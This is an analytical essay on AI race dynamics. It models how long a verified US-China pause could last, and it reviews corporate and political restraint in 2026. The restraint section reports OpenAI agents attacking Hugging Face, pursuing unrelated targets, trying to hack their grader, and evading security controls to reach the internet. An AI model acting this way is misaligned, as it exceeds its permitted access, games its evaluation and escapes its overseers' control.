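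A country could also pause alone, but not for long. Gan extends the takeoff model from the earlier sections to a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause with more safety research lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do. An agreement therefore adds little to a one-year pause, but it allows a longer one, because a leader that stops alone for more than 12 months loses its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

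These figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the other country still has to get through its own takeoff.

### How the follower catches up

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also copies the leader's methods. Copying closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month, so it is fastest when the gap is wide, and at first it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Once the leader stops, less and less remains to copy, and closing the rest of the gap depends on the follower's own slow research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

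However, the 12 months are an input to the model rather than a finding. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated from them how much the follower must be copying.

During the pause, neither country trains better AI, but both keep installing chips. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes it sooner. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts cheating after a year needs 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.74.

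### What monitoring has to achieve

The pause lasts only if both countries prefer keeping it to cheating. Gan gives each country the same four values.

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other country doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.6 |

The values combine assumptions about the costs of development, the worth of surviving and of controlling the future, and the risk of catastrophe. The assumed risk is 10% if both states pause, 20% if only one advances, and 40% if both advance.

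If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the value of a race. With *p* as the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating stops being attractive when *p* reaches 32%.

A shorter response window gives inspectors less time to reach that 32%, so they need more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed costs each country about 10.3 divided by the window in months. The agreement is worth 1.5 to each country (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5.

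| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay it.

### What would make the pause last longer

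| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs one month to restart its own programme | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |

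The calculation stops at month 31.8 because a later cheater would not have time to catch up before Gan's pause is due to end in month 36.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In the takeoff model, it cuts the risk under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the table of values, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries will then pay more for monitoring and gain less by cheating. The research would not slow a secret programme.

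The agreement is much harder to sustain between similar countries. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's prices no agreement could start. At half those prices an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

If the two countries are equal in capability too, a cheater takes the lead immediately. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how long a lead the cheater needs for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all others. The agreement holds until month 12.4 if the cheater needs a 12-month lead, but never starts if six months is enough.

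### How far to trust the 18.9 months

The mechanism is convincing, but the date is unconvincing because the result changes a lot with the assumed risks and, according to Gan, no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

When Gan replaces the risks in the game with those from the takeoff model, a race becomes so dangerous that the leader would not restart it even after catching the follower breaking the agreement. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it from cheating. The threat to restart the race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails within days.

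Cheating may also be less useful than Gan's values imply. If the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

A government would probably want more than a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time. Raising that chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring. At Gan's prices, that would cost more than three times what the agreement is worth, even at the start of the pause.

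Those prices may be far too high. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half the gain from cooperation on the first day. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the initial hardware for verification at single-digit billions of dollars. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

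But the security risk of inspections may matter more than their financial cost. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre isn't training frontier AI may also learn things its government wants to hide. Gan cites earlier research arguing that arms control is rare because of this problem, but leaves the security risk out of the game.

### China's position now and later

Gan's model doesn't depend on the calendar year, so a pause that begins in 2028 lasts as long as one that begins in 2035, all else being equal. An early agreement is easier only if China is further behind now than it will be later, or if it has less compute relative to the United States now than it will have later.

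China has much less compute today, about a fifth of the American total according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) describes the American advantage as an order of magnitude. Spending plans differ even more. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in one year. The gap between the two countries' models is narrower, about 6.5 months in the 80,000 Hours comparison.

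A formula in Gan's appendix can turn these estimates into rough dates. The table applies it, assuming China is 6.5 months behind. The formula leaves out copying, which would shorten every figure, and the table treats each country's compute as if it belonged to one project.

| China's compute compared with America's | Catch-up time at the start | How long the agreement holds at Gan's monitoring cost | How long it holds at half that cost |
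|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 11.9 months | 12 months | 26 months |
| A fifth | 9.2 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Half | 6.3 months | It never starts | 12 months |
| Equal | 4.7 months | It never starts | 6 months |

Suppose the United States waits, and this lets China's compute grow from a fifth of the American total to half. If monitoring gets no cheaper, a six-month pause that was possible before the wait no longer is. If the cost of monitoring halves in the meantime, the pause can last 12 months instead of six, and waiting was the better choice. Altman's argument for a short timeline therefore applies to this safeguard only if China's compute catches up faster than verification improves.

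American export policy will strongly affect how fast China catches up, and it has been unsteady. On 8 December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, the most powerful chip of an older generation. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argued that the rules for advanced chips had become less clear, although official policy was still to keep the best ones from China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none. He added that China would make its own if America didn't sell. His commerce secretary favours sales, while his treasury secretary is more hawkish.

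China's own chip production matters more over a longer period. Forethought thinks China is especially likely to lead by 2035 if it can build its own chip supply chain, and that China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production quickly. For now, China's AI runs on American chips, to quote the title of the 80,000 Hours report. American policy can therefore probably do a lot to preserve the compute gap for the next few years, but much less over ten years.

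Chip controls have a small effect in Gan's model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which it copies adds 2.9 months. This is partly because Gan assumes that the follower copies so much. If that assumption is right, better security at American developers would lengthen the response window more than tighter limits on chips would.

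Both China's resources and its intentions could change. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, an early agreement has another advantage, because neither government would have to abandon an all-out national programme to join it.

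### What has to exist first

Verification has to work from the first day of the pause. Both governments need to declare their data centres and agree on how inspectors will count chips and audit training. They could also use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protections for whistleblowers.

Few people have published an estimate of how long the technology would take to build. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the group's proposal, gives one to two years. If governments started in January 2027, they would have it between January 2028 and January 2029. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the technology would arrive between two months before that date and ten months after it.

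Even two years is probably too little time to put the whole safeguard in place. After developing the technology, governments would still have to install it in existing data centres, train inspectors and negotiate what the inspectors may see. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre and set up research programmes on verification. Both are early steps towards inspecting two countries' AI industries.

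Verification lets the countries check each other's promises instead of trusting them, but they still have to trust the checks. That will be difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong.

Governments can count chips more easily than they can measure AI abilities. According to an estimate in the Kokotajlo interview, about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would track 98.5% of chips. Suppose China has a fifth of America's compute and hides 1.5% of its own. By Gan's formula, China would need about 33 months to close a 6.5-month gap using only the hidden chips, compared with 9.2 months using all its compute. Copying would shorten the 33 months, but restricting China to hidden chips would still delay it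 much more than any likely change in its total compute. To go faster, China would have to use declared data centres, where inspectors should notice.

This makes verification more urgent than reaching an agreement early. An early agreement without a reliable chip count loses most of this protection, while a later agreement with one could work even if China had caught up considerably.

More efficient algorithms could make chip tracking less effective. One reader of *AI 2040*, the group's announcement of Plan A, worried that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, but if the first reader is right, tracking 98.5% of chips would not be enough.

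Plan A assumes that about ten years remain before someone can build significant compute that nobody can track. If so, governments have time to develop verification properly, but they cannot postpone an agreement indefinitely.

### Plan A and its long timeline

In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI under joint rules until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040 to work on safety. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

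Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause, which is enough to build verification even if it takes three times as long as the upper estimate. But the plan depends on governments creating that time by slowing AI down from 2029. If governments began developing verification only when they signed, superintelligence could arrive before they finished, so the first restraints would have to rely on incomplete checks. If OpenAI automates AI research on schedule in 2028, takeoff will have begun before anyone signs.

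The best way to reduce this problem is to start work on verification before there is an agreement. The United States can build a test data centre without China's consent, and the work will be useful whether the agreement comes in 2028 or 2035.

The deal in Plan A also has to last through a five-year pause, more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Plan A partly addresses this by making new compute easy to destroy if the deal fails. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or both could build in third countries, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. A rival could destroy data centres there with less risk of starting a world war. Either arrangement would address the cause of the shrinking window, because a country that cheated would lose the chips it had added during the agreement. But Trump said on 20 November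 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, so the third-country option conflicts with current policy.

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's writers individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. That is a fair criticism of the scenario as a test, though verification would also be useful for a much smaller agreement.

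*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer halt that could last decades. It also says governments are unlikely to adopt the agreement soon, and sets out stages that build up to it. Starting small seems sensible, because two governments could learn whether inspections work before their security depends on them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

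In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up an AI safety channel. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

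Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and let each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also warned against illusions about how much the two countries disagree.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*,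 2026).

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would cover or when the governments would negotiate them. KJZZ describes this as a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. But VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", so he may mean something much weaker than inspections.

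None of these commitments limits AI development or requires either country to declare its chips. The incident channel could help after an accident, but a government running a secret programme would not use it to report itself. If the guardrails are to prepare for a verified pause, a joint declaration of large data centres would be a useful first step, since each government could begin checking the other's list before either had to pause.

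## Whether few decision-makers and a sense of emergency produce restraint

Trump announced the joint guardrails with China the day after he met Xi, and he didn't have to ask Congress first. Two of the arguments for a shorter AI timeline depend on decisions like that. One is that a handful of executives and officials control frontier AI, so there are few people to persuade and they can act quickly. The other is that politicians become willing to act when a danger is near.

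If few decision-makers and a near danger produce restraint, some restraint should have appeared in the second half of 2026. Five American companies led the field, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI expected to have an automated AI researcher in under two years.

### How the two arguments are supposed to work

Restraint may be easier when only a few people have to agree to it. A chief executive can stop a training run with one instruction, while a law needs a majority, a signature and an agency to enforce it. A president can also meet with the heads of every frontier developer at once. This argument fails if the executives agree that AI is moving too fast but carry on anyway, if one of them refuses to slow down, or if the people who took the danger seriously have left by the time it arrives.

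Urgency can produce restraint by moving safeguards up the legislative agenda. Congress passes few major laws a year, but a danger can displace other business when legislators know when it is likely to arrive and whom it would hurt. If everyone could see a danger and no binding law followed, that would count against the argument. Urgency can also weaken restraint, because a government that expects superintelligence in two years may decide to build it before its rival does.

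### The record from June to December 2026

Some leaders wanted rules before anything had gone badly wrong. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In mid-July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models from every company.

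OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Amodei describes them as going after targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that was grading them. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused some training in response, and on 18 August Axios reported a two-week pause.

A day later, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler admitted that the comparison was imperfect because there was no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release, and other AI leaders had endorsed Hassabis's standards body. Either scheme could delay a release, but a company could keep training its next model in the meantime.

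Siegler also mentioned "pacing the frontier", which is the title of an open letter by employees of AI companies. Employees have more influence over these companies than one would expect from their number. Amodei says that when a few recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

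Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all backed him by the next day. Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was right.

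Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models later that month, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September, and Gan expects it to have no effect on the speed of the race. Trump was still talking about winning that month, telling technology executives, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," in a recording quoted by McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*.

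On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to at least January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

| Response | What prompted it | Time since the July attack | Does it bind? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's and New York's AI safety laws, signed in 2025 | Warnings about future risks | Already signed | Yes | No |
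| OpenAI's first pause, announced 18 August | The attack | 5 weeks | No | Yes, for two weeks |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | The attack and faster AI progress | 9 weeks | No | No |
| OpenAI's second pause, by 25 September | A security breach on 20 September | 11 weeks, but only 5 days since the new breach | No | Yes, until OpenAI ends it |
| White House accord, 29 September | Unclear | 11 weeks | No | No |
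| Anthropic's delay, first disclosed 26 October | No incident, according to Amodei | 15 weeks | No | Yes, for at least six weeks |
| A federal law restricting frontier AI | | None after 20 weeks | | |

Companies slowed down without any obligation to do so, and states imposed obligations without slowing anyone down. Nobody did both.

The record partly supports the argument that having few decision-makers produces restraint. A company that wants to stop can do so within days, faster than any legislature can act. But agreement among the leaders on 12 and 13 September did not lead to a joint slowdown, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after his essay.

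### Forecasts, incidents and who hears about them

Incidents brought faster responses than forecasts did. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own systems. Amodei complained about slow institutions in June but called for a slower pace only after the July attack, though he says faster progress was an equally important reason. Anthropic's later delay is the best evidence that a forecast alone can lead a company to hold back, but it came after months of incidents across the industry.

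In that essay, Amodei explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone in a serious way, so researchers would have had little to study. Researchers can now see how alignment goes wrong in today's models, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On his account, restraint became worthwhile because AI had improved, largely regardless of when AGI would arrive.

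That weakens the link between urgency and a short timeline. As with the hospitals' defences, politicians gain no time to respond if the first serious incident and the catastrophe both come two years earlier. They gain time only if AI improves more slowly after the first incident. A short timeline immediately makes forecasts more alarming, but forecasts seem to move politicians less than incidents do.

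For an incident to prompt restraint, people also have to hear about it. Kahn reported in September that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. When few companies can build frontier AI, a small number of people decide what the public learns about its failures. According to Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, leading Democrats called for restrictions in November after learning from Axios about safety alarms inside frontier companies.

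People can also be alarmed by the wrong events. A series of outages hit email, banking and air travel around the November election and added to public fear of AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said an investigation had found no cyberattack. A law passed in response to an outage might do nothing about automated AI research.

### How much Anthropic's restraint slows it down

The six-week delay is short, and the effective delay is probably shorter. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied by January.

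Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see the new run begin. Anthropic had already told investors of the delay on 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing, which listed it as a business risk. Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule really changed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

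Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for such research. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

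The effect of such a rule depends on how good the new model is at research. During the wait, the company carries on with its old model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, then the work done in *w* days of waiting would have taken only *w*/*s* days with it. So for each new model:

delay = w − w/s

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
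|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

These figures are simple arithmetic, and they leave out whatever a company can prepare while it waits. They do show why the rule is attractive. It slows a company only a little while AI contributes little, and more once a new model would cause a sudden jump. But 14 days is too short to matter much. The rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic currently decides which research counts as safety.

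Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Investors didn't seem to mind them. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, although some funds had to buy because a large stock index was adding the company. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower pace helps AI companies financially because each new model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, restraint costs the companies less than they suggest, and they could afford more of it.

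Competition also limits what cautious decision-makers can achieve. Amodei hopes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into racing on both safety and speed, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify the acceleration.

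### When agreement looks like a cartel

Having only five frontier developers makes a joint slowdown easier to negotiate, but it also makes the antitrust problem worse, because together they supply most of the market.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists kinds of cooperation that could help, including joint safety tests, reports of incidents to rivals, and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Felstead mainly argues that fear of an investigation can deter companies from cooperating even if the fear is unfounded. The paper proposes official guidance on what companies may do together and legislation that protects genuine safety cooperation.

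Anthropic asked the US government for such guidance in 2024. By December 2026 OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of UA.News' article on the two companies' proposals. That is little progress for two years in which few people needed to agree. A company can still pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and Congress can order all of them to pause.

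The companies also lack a common way to measure how fast they are progressing. OpenAI proposes tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but Pachocki admits that developers calculate it differently, which makes them hard to compare. Amodei would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements, but he leaves a government agency to set the thresholds. OpenAI's essay does not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

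### Voters, Congress and a presidential veto

Congress responded to the year's events mainly with plans. The Republican majority had focused on promoting AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). After the Democrats won both houses in November, they promised many bills for 2027. Bernie Sanders, a senator who votes with them, wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. In early December, the party was arguing that AI's rapid growth required action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

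Public opinion probably helped, but the best-publicised figure from the election is weak evidence. Brendan Steinhauser, head of an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Newsweek that 81% of voters in the group's own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. HeadTopics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* reports his remark, which includes neither the question's wording nor the sample size. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety. Pollsters would learn more by asking voters whether they would still want companies to slow down if it meant, for example, waiting two extra years for new medicines.

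Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so any law he opposes needs many Republican votes. Sanders thinks Trump can still be persuaded because "he changes his mind every day". That could help if a single decision were enough, but he could also change his mind about a restriction that has to last for years.

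Some states acted sooner. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators passed both before the July attack, so warnings and ordinary legislative work can produce binding rules without an emergency. Trump has tried to stop states from making their own AI laws, while Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

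Another reason to doubt that a short timeline helps is that it leaves fewer elections before AI research is automated, though urgency may make each one matter more. The new Congress begins in January 2027, and the next federal general election is in November 2028. If OpenAI meets its target of automating AI research by March 2028, voters will have no chance to replace Congress or the president before then. If automation comes at the end of 2035, they will have four congressional elections and two presidential ones.

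### Two alarms that led to binding rules

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and international talks began in 1982. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to roughly halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

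The alarm therefore reached people who were already negotiating. They had a forum and a list of chemicals, and had argued about possible limits for years, but the treaty still took another 28 months. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss, so it is hard to say how much the discovery hurried the treaty. The discovery probably mattered more once scientists had settled the cause. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

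The USA PATRIOT Act, which gave the American government wider surveillance powers, passed much faster. The Senate approved it 98 to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Preparation mattered here too, because officials had wanted some of these powers for years. Congress had turned down similar requests in the 1990s, before the attacks created a majority for them.

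Congress had little time to consider how agencies might use the Patriot Act. It set many of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but later made most of them permanent. In 2013 the public learned that the government was relying on one section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that programme in 2015, almost 14 years after the act passed.

| | Montreal Protocol | USA PATRIOT Act | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
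|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to signature | 28 months | 45 days | No federal law after 20 weeks |
| What people had prepared | A negotiating forum and proposed limits | Earlier requests for surveillance powers | State laws, company safety rules and outlines of federal bills |
| What the rules did | Limited production and use of specific chemicals | Expanded government powers | |
| How easily outsiders could check compliance | Fairly easily, by counting chemicals | With difficulty, because much of the activity was secret | With difficulty, because developers train models in private |

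In both cases, what the alarm produced depended largely on earlier work. If an AI disaster happened next month, Congress could quickly pass rules on incident reports or outside audits, because drafts and state examples exist. A precise speed limit would be harder to pass because there is no agreement on what to measure. Congress might instead give the government emergency control over frontier developers, which would stop the race between companies but could start one between governments.

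Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. A short AI timeline would not leave that long to prepare. People can save some time by writing and testing laws before the alarm is raised, so urgency is most useful to those who already have a bill ready.

### How one unwilling member can block the rest

In a small group, each member controls a large part of the frontier. If one of five equal developers refuses to slow down, the other four can restrain only 80% of the work, compared with 98% if one of 50 refuses. The one that keeps going may soon lead, and the others know this, so they may refuse as well. Amodei wants a law for a similar reason, that a single company that doesn't comply could put the public in danger.

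Decision-makers can change quickly, as they did at Google. Hassabis backed Amodei in September, but Koray Kavukcuoglu had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero". Google had released four new versions of its Gemini models in recent months. Kavukcuoglu promised to keep human oversight of self-improving AI, and nothing he said rules out accepting a common law. Still, Hassabis's endorsement should not be counted as Google's agreement to slow down.

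A small group is fragile when it includes a member whose consent the others need. Trump, for example, can block a bill unless two-thirds of Congress overrules him. The unwillingness of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, matters less. He disagrees with Amodei and Altman about the need to slow down and earns money when they buy more chips, but he can't make them train a model.

The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem in two ways. It took effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of consumption had joined, so the first to ratify did not have to act alone. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. An AI law could similarly deny chips or cloud computing to developers that ignored a limit on the speed of development. Companies could not lawfully organise that boycott themselves, so a government would have to.

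American restraint could still be useful even if China, the most common example of an unwilling rival, refused to join. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the Chinese lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if Chinese developers could not follow American work. Suppose following that work saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay releasing new models by an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have about six months' less new material to learn from, so the true gap might barely change. If American companies slow the research itself, ChinaTalk expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it.

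The AI Futures Project is less hopeful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, much longer than the American lead. The group wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to negotiate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

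These views conflict less than they seem to. The leader can stop alone for months but not for several years, as in Gan's model of two countries. The longer alignment research takes, therefore, the more Chinese participation matters.

### The price of leaving power with a few people

A small group that could stop AI quickly could also use it to take power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing a concentration of power as a benefit of competition, which counts against the argument that having fewer developers is safer.

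Forethought has estimated how the risk of extreme power concentration changes with the date when AI research becomes fully automated. It defines extreme concentration as fewer than 20 people ending up in control of approximately all of the world's resources within the next century, and it assumes that AI itself does not take over. One of the estimate's two contributors puts the chance of avoiding such concentration at 76% if full automation arrives by the end of 2027, 80% if it arrives by 2035, and 75% if it arrives by 2045.

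Extreme concentration can happen in two ways in this calculation. China may gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which Forethought assumes a chance of about 50% that a tiny group ends up in control. Or the United States may gain that advantage and then suffer a coup. So:

chance of concentration = (chance of Chinese dominance × 50%) + (chance of American dominance × chance of a coup)

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
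|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China dominates | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance that the United States dominates | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of a coup if the United States dominates | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Concentration after Chinese dominance | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Concentration after American dominance | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance of avoiding both, from these inputs | 76.3% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Forethought's stated estimate | 76% | 80% | 75% |

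The inputs reproduce the first two estimates but give 72.5% for 2045 instead of 75%. Forethought offers them as rough figures, and lowering the 50% assumption for China to 45% would produce 75%.

In the 2027 case, most danger comes from an American coup. Forethought expects an early takeoff to be faster and the world to be less prepared, which would make it easier for a small group to act before others could stop it. By 2045, nearly all the danger comes from Chinese dominance. The middle date looks best because the risk of a coup has fallen a lot by then, while the chance of Chinese dominance hasn't yet risen as far.

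The other contributor puts the chance of avoiding extreme concentration at 80.1%, 86.5% and 80.1%. This contributor estimates a 90%, 75% and 60% chance that any country gains a decisive advantage, and a 95%, 80% and 50% chance that the United States rather than China wins the race. With the same 50% assumption for China, these estimates imply that American dominance leads to extreme concentration about 21%, 10% and 16% of the time. The two contributors agree that 2035 is safest, but differ about how dangerous American dominance would be in 2045.

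Small changes to the inputs can reverse the order. If better safeguards halved the risk of an American coup at every date, the first contributor's inputs would give 86% for 2027 and 82% for 2035, and early arrival would look safer. If Chinese dominance were no more likely than American dominance to end in extreme concentration, the figures would be 79%, 92% and 94%, and the latest date would look safest. The case against a long timeline therefore depends heavily on the guess that Chinese dominance is more likely to end that way.

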